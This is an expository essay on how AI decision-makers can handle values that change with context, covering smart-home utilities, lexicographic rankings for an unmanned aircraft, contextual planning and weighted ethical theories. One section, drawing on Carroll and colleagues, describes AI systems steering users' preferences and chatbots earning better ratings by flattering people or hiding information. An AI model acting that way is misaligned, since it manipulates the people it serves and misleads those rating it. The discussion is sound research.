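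They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. This result compares averages from two different reward functions, so it assumes they share a common scale.

A single value function guarantees an answer, since it assigns one number to "asleep in the dark" and another to "woken by a bright light", but the designer still has to choose the numbers. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which including θ in the description of the state doesn't settle which reward function should evaluate what happens. They add that the mathematics may not settle it either, because the influence that seems sinister in Bob's case can seem welcome when a different story is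 attached to the same numbers.

### Paying to change back

An old objection to preferences that change over time is that they make people exploitable. Pettigrew illustrates it with a friend who has spare tickets for two musicals on the same evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning, you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little for that ticket instead of taking the one for *In the Heights* for free. In the afternoon, you change your mind and pay a little more to swap, so you have paid twice and end up with the ticket you could have had for free.

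A house that changes its utilities at nightfall also pays repeatedly, to turn the light on every evening and off every night. But a lit evening and a dark night are different outcomes, and the residents want both, so someone who sells presses of the switch to this house is providing a service. Suppose each press costs 0.1. Ignoring the daytime, switching off at night and on again in the evening gives the energy saver a total of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per day. Leaving the light on all the time scores 0, and leaving it off scores −8.

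The reply depends on how much utility each press subtracts, though. If each press subtracts 0.8, switching off at night is still worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and switching on in the evening is also worthwhile. Each decision is sensible by the utilities in force at the time. Yet the daily total is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the house would do better to leave the light on. To notice this, it has to look ahead and add an evening's utilities to a night's, which requires a common scale. If the evening utilities were divided by ten, including the amount subtracted for the evening press, the total would be 1 − 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.12, and switching twice a day would be the better plan.

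A worse problem arises when the house makes decisions in one context about events in another. Suppose that on Sunday someone sets a timer to turn on the lights for a party the following Saturday evening. Each change to the timer loses 0.5 utility. On Sunday night the house reviews the setting by its night utilities, under which being able to see has no value. Cancelling saves electricity worth 1, so it cancels. On Monday morning the default utilities apply, and lights at the party are worth 9 again, so it restores the setting. By Saturday evening, it has cancelled and restored the setting six times each, losing 6 utility in total. The lighting at the party is the same as if the house had left the timer alone.

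The reply about different outcomes fails in this case, because the house paid twelve times and ended up where it started, just like the person with the theatre tickets. The house went wrong by using the utilities of the context in which it decides, when the residents care about the context in which the lights come on. A single function that assigns a value to "dark during Saturday's party" gives the same answer no matter when the house decides.

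Pettigrew argues that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational, because you may never meet a friend who offers those tickets at those prices. Other preferences would have avoided the double payment, but none would serve you better in every situation. Suppose your friend had offered only one choice, in the morning. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have picked the ticket that your actual morning self liked less. There is no neutral standpoint for judging which set of preferences does better overall.

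This argument is persuasive about people, but less so about the timer. Night follows evening every day, so the designer knows the troublesome sequence will occur. We can also judge the result from the residents' standpoint, since they want lights at their party and still want them at midnight.

### Finding a common scale

One simple way to make contexts comparable is to give the worst outcome in each a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Pettigrew calls this the zero-one rule and rejects it. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrifying possibilities. Each one becomes the new worst outcome, with a utility of 0, and this raises the utility of every outcome between it and the best. The utility of a lemon ice cream therefore rises, although Michael likes it no more than before.

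The rule also handles the light badly. It rescales light on to 1 and light off to 0 in the evening, and does the reverse at night. If the house assigns a 60% probability to night, switching the light off scores 0.6 and leaving it on scores 0.4, so the light goes off. The rule gives saving a little electricity at night the same weight as being able to see in the evening, because each is the most at stake in its context.

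A better idea is to anchor every context to something that matters equally in all of them, such as safety. In JUNO's default model, safety is worth 50. Dividing the whole evening table by ten would reduce this to 5 in the evening while leaving it at 50 at night. If people care about safety equally at both times, *k* must be 1, and the uncertain house leaves the light on. Electricity would be a poor anchor for a household that pays less for it at night.

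Pettigrew examines a similar proposal by Jacob Ross for people unsure which moral theory is correct, and finds that it doesn't work for people whose values change. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as before. But a complete outcome also includes her job, which she now values differently, so no complete outcome keeps the same utility. At most, the difference in utility between having chocolate and having vanilla stays the same when everything else is equal. That difference fixes the unit of the utility scale but not its zero. Anchoring to safety therefore helps the house with the unreliable clock, where only the unit matters, but it doesn't settle whether the house should wake the sleepers.

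JUNO's default model already implies a partial common scale of this kind, since safety and electricity keep their default values at night. JUNO needs a common scale within each context because it adds default and updated values together. If someone wrote the fire update in units ten times as large as everyone else's, the house would make bad trade-offs during a fire. But JUNO never compares the worth of 50 points of safety at night with that of 50 in the evening. If someone multiplied every utility in force at night by ten, after all the updates, the utilitarian agent would permit the same actions. Dennis and colleagues therefore didn't need to choose numbers that are comparable across contexts, and anyone who reuses such numbers in a planner should first check whether they are.

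Pettigrew's own solution fixes both the unit and the zero. He suggests comparing the difference in utility between two outcomes at one time with the difference in a single outcome's utility before and after a change of values. The designer of the house could ask the residents to make similar comparisons. Suppose a lit evening is worth 9 and a dark one 0, as in JUNO's default model without safety. The residents might say that an undisturbed night is as good as a lit evening, and that a night when a bright light wakes them is as far below a dark evening as a lit evening is above it. The undisturbed night is then worth 9 and the disturbed one −9.

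These imaginary answers also reveal a mistake in JUNO's night utilities, which put the two nights only 2 points apart, 1 for electricity and 1 for waking the residents. If a point of electricity is worth the same at night as in the evening, the residents' answers imply that waking them should subtract 17 points. No decision about whether to light a sleeping house would have exposed the mistake, because JUNO would leave the lights off with either number.

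People may not be able to make such comparisons. Pettigrew doubts that someone without children can accurately imagine the values they would have as a parent, so he rejects another method that relies on imagining oneself in someone else's position. The residents of a house don't have this difficulty, since they experience both evening and night every day. The difficulty would be more serious for a care robot whose patient is about to have an operation that could change their whole outlook.

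### Choosing which utilities to use

With a common scale, the designer can compare contexts but still has to decide which context's utilities apply to an outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can influence people's reward functions, and five of their ideas also apply to the house.

The simplest option is to use the utilities in force at the start, as JUNO does. This protects the sleepers and requires no comparison between contexts. But it also produces the absurd behaviour with the timer, because night utilities govern Saturday's party, and it doesn't reliably prevent steering. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that goes by that ambition should urge him to become a poet, and should keep urging him after he has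 become one and found that he hates it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule has the system keep him that way and draw him back if he loses interest. JUNO avoids this entrenchment because it starts afresh in every cycle. If a sleeper gets up without the house's help, the next cycle uses the utilities for people who are awake.

Using the utilities in force at the end has the opposite fault, since it rewards the house for changing people's values to suit its actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a common way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people rate a response after they have read it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

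The designer could also forbid the house to change the context at all. The house then couldn't wake people to raise its score, but it also couldn't wake them in a fire. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only plan a rule of this type allowed was to do nothing. Such a rule is also hard to obey, because, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment*, any system people interact with will shape what they want, whether or not its designers intend it to. Even an ordinary living-room light probably keeps some people up later than they would stay up in the dark.

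Another approach is to act only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing under the utilities of every context. Carroll and colleagues propose this as a way of allowing influence that is clearly beneficial. An advantage is that it needs no common scale, because each set of utilities is compared only with itself. Evacuating sleepers from a fire passes, scoring 50 − 1 = 49 under the night utilities and 50 under the default utilities. But turning on a light in the evening scores −1 under the night utilities, which give it no benefit and count the electricity, so a house that followed this rule strictly would never turn on a light.

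The most promising rule for a house is to use the utilities that would have applied at each moment if the house had done nothing. The sleepers would have stayed asleep, so the night utilities apply to waking them, and the light scores −2. The guests would have been awake on Saturday evening anyway, so the default utilities apply to the party, and the timer stays set. The choice of zero also doesn't matter under this rule, because the house's actions can't affect which utilities apply. A constant added to one context's totals therefore raises every plan's total by the same amount, and an anchor such as safety is enough even though it fixes only the unit.

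| Utilities the house uses | Wake sleepers with a light | Cancel the party timer at night | Wake sleepers in a fire | Light the room in the evening | Common scale needed for plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in force at the start | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Those in force at the end | yes | no | yes | yes | unit and zero |
| Those of each moment, with changes of context forbidden | no | no | no | only if it keeps nobody up | unit |
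| Those of every context, which must all agree | no | no | yes | no | none |
| Those that would apply if the house did nothing | no | no | yes | yes | unit |

The last rule can go wrong if the house wakes somebody by mistake. They would have been asleep if the house had done nothing, so the night utilities still apply and the house leaves them to find their way in the dark. The designer can prevent this by basing each decision on what would happen if the house did nothing *from then on*. But a mistake then changes the values by which the house judges its next action, which brings back some of the old problem. "Doing nothing" can also be ambiguous. For example, if the lights are already on, leaving them on may be what keeps people awake.

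Carroll and colleagues object that such a rule gives up on helping people improve on the values they would have had anyway. This hardly matters for a light switch but matters a great deal for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose may be to change how someone sees things. They conclude that every objective they considered either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that designers will have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

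Later work mostly tries to specify what that judgement should consider. Kanwal and Tran want designers to limit and monitor a system's influence, and to ask whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether manipulation produced them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from changes it may be right to ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing why the preference changed. A change that comes from thinking harder about a case has a better claim to be followed than one that comes from skipping half the information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population, whose norms may change while the system is in use.

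This question is easier for the house, because its designer usually knows why a context changed. The house has no effect on when night falls, but if a bright light is on at three in the morning, the house turned it on. The designer can record that difference in the model by marking which guards the available actions can make true or false. Only those guards need the extra care, and for the rest the reasoner can safely take the context as given.

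## Ranking values separately in each context

A ranking has no unit or zero point, so a designer who can't put evening and night on a common scale may prefer to rank the values in each context instead of assigning them numbers. For the house light, two rankings are enough. By day and in the evening, being able to see comes first and saving electricity second. At night the order is reversed. In the evening, people couldn't see with the light off, so it stays on however much electricity it uses. At night, saving electricity comes first, so the light goes off. By day, people can see with the light on or off, so the two options tie on the first value, and the light goes off because that saves electricity.

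A ranking of this type is *lexicographic*, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose the values in order of importance are $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and $v_i(x)$ is how well option *x* does on the *i*-th value. Then *x* is better than *y* if, for some *k*,

$$v_k(x)>v_k(y)\quad\text{and}\quad v_i(x)=v_i(y)\ \text{ for all } i<k$$

A reasoner that adds up utilities will accept a loss in one value for a large enough gain in another, whereas a lexicographic reasoner ranks its values and never lets a gain in a lower one make up for a loss in a higher one. Asimov's laws of robotics are a familiar example, since a robot must obey orders unless doing so conflicts with protecting people from harm.

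### An aircraft with a ranking for each phase of flight

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a reasoner called ETHAN, a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. ETHAN normally follows ready-made plans that obey the Rules of the Air. It uses its ethical ranking only if no plan fits the situation, or if it has tried the plans it has and they aren't working. It then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating.

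Each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is a context with its own numbered list of concerns, and a higher number means a more serious violation. ETHAN first compares the most serious violation in each plan. If two plans are equally bad in that respect, it compares the next most serious violations, and so on. For example, suppose the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up to take off:

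| Route | What it risks | Ranks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damaging itself, hitting runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | damaging itself, hitting an airport worker | 1 and 3 |
| Straight on | hitting a manned aircraft | 4 |

The aircraft turns left. (The program printed in the paper has these four ranks upside down, with 4 for damaging the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned one. By ETHAN's own rule, that version would go straight on. It's the same type of slip as leaving out a minus sign in a utility table.)

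In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. Landing in a field with people in it violates concerns ranked 5 and 2, landing in a field with power lines violates those ranked 4, 3, 2 and 1, and landing on an empty public road violates those ranked 4 and 2. ETHAN first rules out the field with people, because only that option violates a concern ranked 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines violates a concern ranked 3, so ETHAN chooses the road.

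ETHAN checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so its ranking is easy to turn back into utilities. In the low-fuel case there is one concern at each rank from 1 to 5, so we can give them utilities of −1, −2, −4, −8 and −16. Each number outweighs all the smaller ones combined. The power lines then total −15, the field with people −18 and the road −10, which matches ETHAN's order. For a short list of yes-or-no violations, a lexicographic ranking is therefore equivalent to a utility table whose penalties rise steeply with rank.

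Some differences between ETHAN's contexts are factual. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. A general ranking underlies the concrete lists, with harming people worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. But the concrete lists don't always follow it. On the runway, hitting the lights is ranked worse than damaging the aircraft, although the lights are property. This may be justified, since the next pilot to land needs the lights, but ETHAN has no procedure for deriving one ranking from the other.

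Someone outside the program has to supply the ranking for each context. When Dennis and colleagues introduced JUNO, they pointed out that the work on ETHAN did not explain how this would happen. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) showed that the agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical. But "most ethical" means highest in the ranking the agent was given.

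The first version of ETHAN also assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that the designer knows all the contexts in advance. Suppose two contexts overlap, and hitting an animal ranks above damaging the aircraft in one, while breaking a flight rule ranks above damaging the aircraft in the other. Each ranking is complete by itself, but neither compares hitting the animal with breaking the rule, so ETHAN can't choose between a plan that risks one and a plan that risks the other. For unfamiliar contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest that each context could have its own program, which would receive the aircraft's general concerns and return a list of the concrete outcomes that would violate them there.

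### A ranking for each audience

Researchers studying argument reached a similar design by asking why reasonable people disagree. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of some people wanting higher taxes for the sake of equality and others wanting lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Both sides may agree about what taxes do and that equality and enterprise are both good, and differ only in which value they put first.

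Bench-Capon represents a debate as a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and the value each argument promotes. An *audience* is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) gives the example of Sarah, who can't afford both a holiday and a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but the attack fails because Sarah cares more about the holiday. The same attack succeeds for Jeremy, who loves cars.

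In the house, the arguments "switch the light off to save electricity" and "leave it on so that people can see" attack each other. An evening audience accepts the second, and a night audience accepts the first. Bench-Capon's audiences are usually people, but the method requires only an ordering of values, so a designer can treat each context as an audience. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention that courts in different places and periods may accept different arguments.

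This makes it possible to find conclusions that don't depend on the ranking. Suppose an argument from safety attacks an argument from economy, which attacks a second argument from economy, which attacks the argument from safety. If safety ranks higher, the attack on the safety argument fails. If economy ranks higher, the safety argument's own attack fails, so the first economy argument defeats the second, which was the only one attacking safety. Both audiences therefore accept the argument from safety, and the designer doesn't need to decide which value comes first.

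Given a single ordering of values, a program can quickly work out which arguments to accept, provided that no set of arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle. Checking whether an argument is accepted under every possible ordering is much harder in general. This problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Ten values have 3,628,800 orderings, but a designer with five contexts can check only the five orderings in use, as long as no new context turns up.

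Atkinson and Bench-Capon include facts by treating truth as a value that every audience must rank first, even though audiences can rank other values differently. Otherwise an audience that badly wanted to save electricity could reject the argument that it is dark outside.

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, applies value orderings to artificial agents, using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper needs food. Ranking life above pleasure suggests that the ant should give up a feast to save the grasshopper, but Bench-Capon argues that the answer also depends on why the grasshopper is hungry. If the two had agreed to take turns working, refusing to share would break a promise. If the grasshopper was merely idle, feeding it may encourage more idleness. A context may therefore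 have to include events from months earlier, which a sensor that detects only the present would miss.

The designer still supplies the ordering, but Bench-Capon thinks the ordering makes the agent's decisions easier to explain. When something goes wrong, people can criticise a reason such as "it put its own record before the team's success". They learn much less from "it maximised expected utility", because the choice that mattered may be hidden among many weights.

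### Planning a route through several contexts

ETHAN applies one ranking at each decision, but a journey can pass through several contexts, and a choice made in one affects what happens in the next. Rustagi and colleagues designed a planner for this situation using a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states (such as every position on a map), the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A solution, called a *policy*, specifies an action for every state.

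Their version, the *contextual lexicographic Markov decision process*, has several objectives instead of one, each with its own rewards, and one of them is to reach a goal. It also includes:

- a list of contexts;
- a ranking of the objectives for each context, and different rewards if necessary;
- a map that assigns each state to one context;
- a ranking of the contexts themselves.

Context affects what the agent should aim for, but not what its actions do.

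The main example is a partly self-driving car that should arrive quickly, keep pedestrians safe and avoid uneven surfaces. In urban areas, pedestrian safety comes first. On the highway, where there are normally no pedestrians, travel time comes first. In a construction zone, the car should first avoid uneven surfaces, then protect pedestrians, then save time. A bumpy city street may count as both an urban area and a construction zone, in which case the map assigns it to whichever context ranks higher.

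The planner works in four steps:

1. *Solve each context alone.* For each context, it computes a policy as if the whole map belonged to that context.
2. *Merge the policies.* In each state, the car uses the action from the policy for that state's context.
3. *Look for dead ends.* The planner gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else, and calculates what each state is worth under the merged policy. A state worth 0 has no chance of leading to the goal.
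4. *Repair the policy.* Among the contexts of the stuck states, the planner finds the lowest-ranked one. It recomputes the actions for that context and every context below it, while keeping the actions for higher contexts fixed. If some states are still stuck, it includes the next context up, and continues until the policy works or it has recomputed everything.

Rustagi and colleagues prove that the repair will find a policy with no dead ends if one exists. In the worst case, the repair's running time grows with the square of the number of contexts and the square of the number of states.

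### How sensible rankings can lead in circles

The third step is needed even though each policy was sensible before the merge. Suppose a car on a city street can reach its destination in 5 minutes by driving past a school. It can also drive 2 minutes to a highway junction and take the highway for another 15 minutes, meeting no pedestrians. At the junction, it can still return to the street and drive past the school instead.

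The urban policy puts safety first, so it sends the car from the street to the junction, where it would continue on the highway. The highway policy puts time first. It sends the car from the junction back to the street because going past the school takes 2 + 5 = 7 minutes and the highway takes 15. Either policy would get the car to its destination if it applied everywhere. The merged policy takes the urban action on the street and the highway action at the junction, so the car drives back and forth between the two forever.

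This happens because the planner computes each policy as though the car's priorities would never change. The urban policy leads to the junction because the planner assumes that safety will still come first there. The house that set and cancelled its party timer had a similar problem, since it judged events in another context by its current values.

JUNO's consistency condition wouldn't detect the loop, because it compares only contexts that can apply at the same time. The street and the junction are in different places, so no state belongs to both contexts. To find this type of conflict, someone has to examine whole sequences of actions.

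The repair depends on which context ranks higher:

| Higher context | Action that stays fixed | Action that changes | Resulting route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | street to junction | at the junction, take the highway | 17 minutes, no pedestrians |
| Highway | junction to street | on the street, go past the school | 5 minutes from the street |

Both repairs get the car to its destination, but only one avoids the school. The rankings within each context don't determine which repair is right, so the choice depends entirely on how the contexts are ranked against each other.

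### How well the repair works

Rustagi and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated settings. In one, an underwater robot modelled on a salp, a jelly-like sea animal, carries chemical samples while trying to avoid damaging coral and wasting its battery in strong currents. In another, a warehouse robot delivers packages, avoiding slippery tiles and narrow corridors where people work. In the third, a taxi tries to drop passengers off quickly, use roads suited to self-driving and avoid potholes. Each setting had five versions, and the results are averages over 100 trials:

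| | Salp robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts without repair | 19.8% | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Goal reached without repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Conflicts with repair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal reached with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So conflicts are common in ordinary-looking problems, and the repair removed all of them. Conflicts can also arise when objectives are weighted instead of ranked. Rustagi and colleagues tested an earlier method, in which a neural network chooses actions by weighting the objectives differently from state to state. It had conflicts in all three settings (28.7%, 11.2% and 4.2%), though some may come from errors in the network's learning. An older lexicographic planner, which they adapted to handle several contexts, reached the goal in only 28.3% of the warehouse trials.

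They also compared the methods by their worst result on any objective, and their planner with repair did best. This is a slightly odd test for a lexicographic planner, which is supposed to sacrifice a lower objective whenever a higher one requires it. The good result shows that the objectives didn't conflict very badly in these settings, but not that the planner would protect the lower ones if they did.

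Finally, they tried the warehouse task indoors with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, running five trials for each method. The robot never reached its goal without the repair, but with it, the robot delivered the package and scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery areas and 0.93 for staying out of workers' way. This supports the claim that the loops are a practical problem, though it is a small test in one room.

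### Learning which context applies

All these results assume that someone has given the planner the context of each state. Rustagi and colleagues also tried to learn the contexts from an expert's behaviour. Their program computes a policy for each context and compares it with the expert's actions. If the expert slows down on some street, and only the urban policy calls for slowing down there, that street is probably urban. The program also uses the rewards it observes, since these can differ between contexts. When two contexts are equally likely, it assigns the state to the one that ranks higher.

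The "expert" was simulated and had complete knowledge of the problem, and the program received ten of its journeys in each version. With the learned map, the salp robot reached its goal 97.2% of the time, the warehouse robot 96.4% and the taxi only 62.8%. The taxi's results also varied widely, with a reported spread of about 36 percentage points. The physical robot did about as well with a learned map as with the correct one.

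The taxi often failed even though the planner found no conflicts in its policy. The planner counts a state as a conflict only if the chance of reaching the goal from it is exactly zero, so a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving would pass. A designer using this check for anything important should require a reasonable probability of success instead.

Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of journeys and expect more data to help. But more journeys can't settle every case, because when all the contexts recommend the same action, watching the expert doesn't show which one applies. This is harmless unless the repair later changes the action. If it does, the new action will follow whatever ranking the program happened to assign.

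### The fixed ranking one level up

The planner lets the order of safety, time and comfort vary from place to place, but its designer still needs a fixed ranking of the contexts. This ranking determines which context a state belongs to when several apply, which context's plan has to change when the car would otherwise go in circles, and which context the program uses when it can't tell which one applies.

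Ordering contexts is less demanding. It only requires deciding which context takes priority when two call for conflicting plans, not whether a safe city street is better than a fast highway. Three contexts are also easier to rank than every combination of safety, time and comfort.

But a ranking of contexts can still give the wrong result. In the taxi setting, the self-driving context ranks above the one for rough terrain. If a road suited to self-driving has potholes, the taxi uses the self-driving ranking, in which the passenger's comfort comes last. That may be reasonable for small potholes and unreasonable for deep ones, but the ranking of contexts is the same for both. The designer could add a context for deep potholes, which would need its own place in the ranking.

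The same happens if the order of the contexts should depend on the circumstances. Perhaps urban should normally rank above highway, but not for an ambulance carrying a patient. The designer can add "urban, emergency" and "highway, emergency" to the list and rank all four. The designer can also write two rankings of contexts and a rule for choosing between them, but that rule is then fixed. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that defining the contexts and matching them with rankings of objectives raise ethical as well as technical questions, and that the answers often rest on the subjective judgement of domain experts.

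### What a strict ranking costs

In the construction zone, the car ranks avoiding uneven surfaces above protecting pedestrians. Taken literally, this means it should accept any increase in the danger to pedestrians to avoid the slightest extra bump. Rustagi and colleagues probably meant only that rough ground deserves much more attention in a construction zone than elsewhere. A lexicographic ranking can't represent that, because it gives each value infinitely more weight than the values below it.

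The urban ranking is more appealing but has the same problem. A car that puts safety strictly first would have to drive an extra hour to reduce the risk of an accident by one in a billion. Few people would want that, and everyone who drives to the shops when they could stay at home accepts a small risk for convenience. ETHAN's ranking also ignores the size of a violation. It treats a plan that might injure one person as just as serious as a plan that might injure fifty, because both violate "do not collide with people".

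The second value in a ranking counts only when options tie on the first, and precise measurement makes exact ties rare. If the program measured risk to nine decimal places, the car's second and third objectives would make almost no difference to its behaviour.

Steep utilities can't fully reproduce such a ranking either, although they could reproduce ETHAN's. Suppose an hour of travel time has a utility of −60 and the designer gives safety a weight *w*. However large *w* is, an improvement in safety smaller than 60/*w* is still not worth an hour. A standard result in economics is that when two values vary continuously, no function that gives each outcome a single number can represent a lexicographic ordering of the outcomes. So a reasoner can have one consistent ordering of all outcomes and still have no utility function.

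An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences. Suppose the car treats two routes as equally safe if their risks differ by less than 1 in a million, and then takes the faster one:

| Route | Risk per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30 |
| B | 1.6 | 20 |
| C | 2.2 | 10 |

B beats A because the two count as equally safe and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 1.2 and A is safer. These preferences form a cycle, so they are not an ordering.

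The car can avoid the circle by comparing every route with the safest one available. A and B are then safe enough, and the car takes B. But if roadworks close A, the safest remaining route is B. Compared with B, C is safe enough, so the car switches to C. Closing a road the car wasn't going to use has changed its choice, just as removing the biggest piece of cake changed what the guest could take.

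A fixed standard of "safe enough" avoids both problems. Bench-Capon makes a related point about needs such as food and drink, where having more brings no benefit once someone has enough. A designer could therefore rank "enough food" first instead of "as much food as possible", and consider other values once everyone has eaten. But a fixed standard creates a sharp cutoff, so a route that just misses it loses to one that just meets it, even if the second takes hours longer.

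*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses minimum standards without ranking the values. Each agent sets a minimum level for every value and accepts an outcome only if it meets all of them. In one example, an agent requires level 1 on one value and level 2 on another. An outcome with levels 2 and 1 fails, because exceeding the first minimum doesn't compensate for missing the second. This prevents a top-ranked value from always overriding the others, but the standards don't determine which of two acceptable outcomes is better, or which outcome is least bad when all of them fall short.

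Despite these drawbacks, a strict ranking makes sense where people would refuse any trade, or where the lower values could never add up to enough to matter. In the smart home, nobody would want the house to delay an evacuation to save electricity, however much it saved. But people do trade lights and games against each other. A designer could put safety first in every context, define it in broad categories so that most everyday options tie on safety, and use utilities to choose among them. JUNO's Kantian agent already worked this way, applying a veto first and utilities second.

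## Letting context change the weight of a theory or a reason

A weight can change by degrees, unlike a place in a ranking, so a car could give a smooth ride somewhat more weight in a construction zone without putting it ahead of the pedestrians. Some designs keep each evaluation of an action fixed and let the context determine how much it counts.

A whole ethical theory is the largest thing a designer can weight this way. *Accounting for Context*, by Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, starts from a standard way of handling moral disagreement. Each theory scores every action and has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that here represents the share of people who support the theory. The reasoner multiplies each score by the theory's credence, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. But people usually express their support in simplified exercises such as trolley problems,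 which leave out most of what a robot will face. Szabo and Modgil therefore want the robot to adjust the credences in each situation it faces.

### A robot in a burning hospital

Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can fight only one of two fires. The left room contains scarce insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts. The right room contains an unconscious patient, who will die without help. A utilitarian theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A deontological theory, here just the rule "fight fires where someone is in immediate danger", scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. The credences start at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology.

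The utilitarian score for the left room depends on a forecast about the blockade, which FROBO lacks the time and computing power to make well, while the rule needs no forecast. Szabo and Modgil represent this difference with a *contextual feature*, a function *g*(*x*, *t*) that measures how well theory *t* can assess action *x* in the circumstances. Its values are above 0 and at most 1, so context can never reduce a theory's weight to zero. When the feature is limited resources, *g* is 0.1 for utilitarianism applied to the left room and 1 for every other combination of theory and action.

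Their product rule multiplies the original credence *c*(*t*) by all the features:

$$c_x(t)=\alpha_x\,c(t)\prod_i g_i(x,t)$$

The constant $\alpha_x$ makes the credences for action *x* add up to 1. For the left room, utilitarianism gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and deontology gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

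Their minimum rule takes the smallest of the original credence and the features, then rescales in the same way. For the left room this gives 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.2 and 0.8. Szabo and Modgil call the rule risk-averse, because a good value on one feature can't make up for a bad value on another. Oddly, the rule can also erase a difference in public support. If both theories handle an action equally badly and get 0.3, the minimum rule makes their credences equal, while the product rule leaves them at 0.6 and 0.4 because both shrink in proportion.

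| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Product rule | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Minimum rule | 0.2 | 1.2 |

FROBO saves the patient in all three rows, so in this example the adjustment doesn't affect the decision. It would if the rule scored the right room 1 instead of 3. The left room would then win by 0.6 to 0.4 without an adjustment, and lose by 0.13 to 0.4 under the product rule.

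The credences now differ between the two rooms, so the designer needs meaningful zero points as well as units. If the deontological scores were 10 and 13 instead of 0 and 3, they would still differ by 3, but the product rule would send FROBO to the insulin, with a score of 8.83 against 5.2.

Szabo and Modgil consider other factors besides limited resources. Uncertainty about distant consequences should lower the credence in utilitarianism. An unfamiliar situation should lower the credence in theories that rely on rules, since whoever banned vehicles from a park probably wasn't thinking of ambulances. The available options can matter too. Suppose people judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. If the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, with some risk of injury to the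 passenger and one pedestrian, the sharp swerve may become more than morality requires. Treating the available options as part of the context makes the verdict on one option depend on the others, as with the last pieces of cake.

Nobody has measured any of these features, and Szabo and Modgil don't claim that either rule describes how people reason or how a machine should. An adjusted credence is also hard to interpret. A slow processor doesn't change how many people support utilitarianism, so the 0.13 is no longer a share of the population. It combines public support with the reliability of a calculation. A designer who wants others to check the numbers would do better to record the two separately.

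### When every theory prefers the option that loses

Under the *weak Pareto principle*, if every theory scores one action above another, the combined ranking must also place it higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that their adjustments can violate this principle. In their example, the deontological theory is replaced by a two-level utilitarian one, which calculates consequences only where it has no rule. Its rule about saving lives gives the right room a score of 3. It has no rule about insulin, so it calculates a score of 4 for the left room. The other theory, act utilitarianism, calculates every score and still gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, so both theories score the left room higher.

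FROBO's computing power is now so limited that every calculated score gets a feature of 0.1. Only the score that comes from a rule gets 1. The product rule then gives these credences:

| | Left: score | Left: credence | Right: score | Right: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

FROBO goes to the right room, even though both theories recommend the left one. For the left room, both features are 0.1, so they cancel when the rule rescales the credences, and FROBO treats these scores as if they were all reliable. For the right room, most of the weight moves to the theory that scores it higher.

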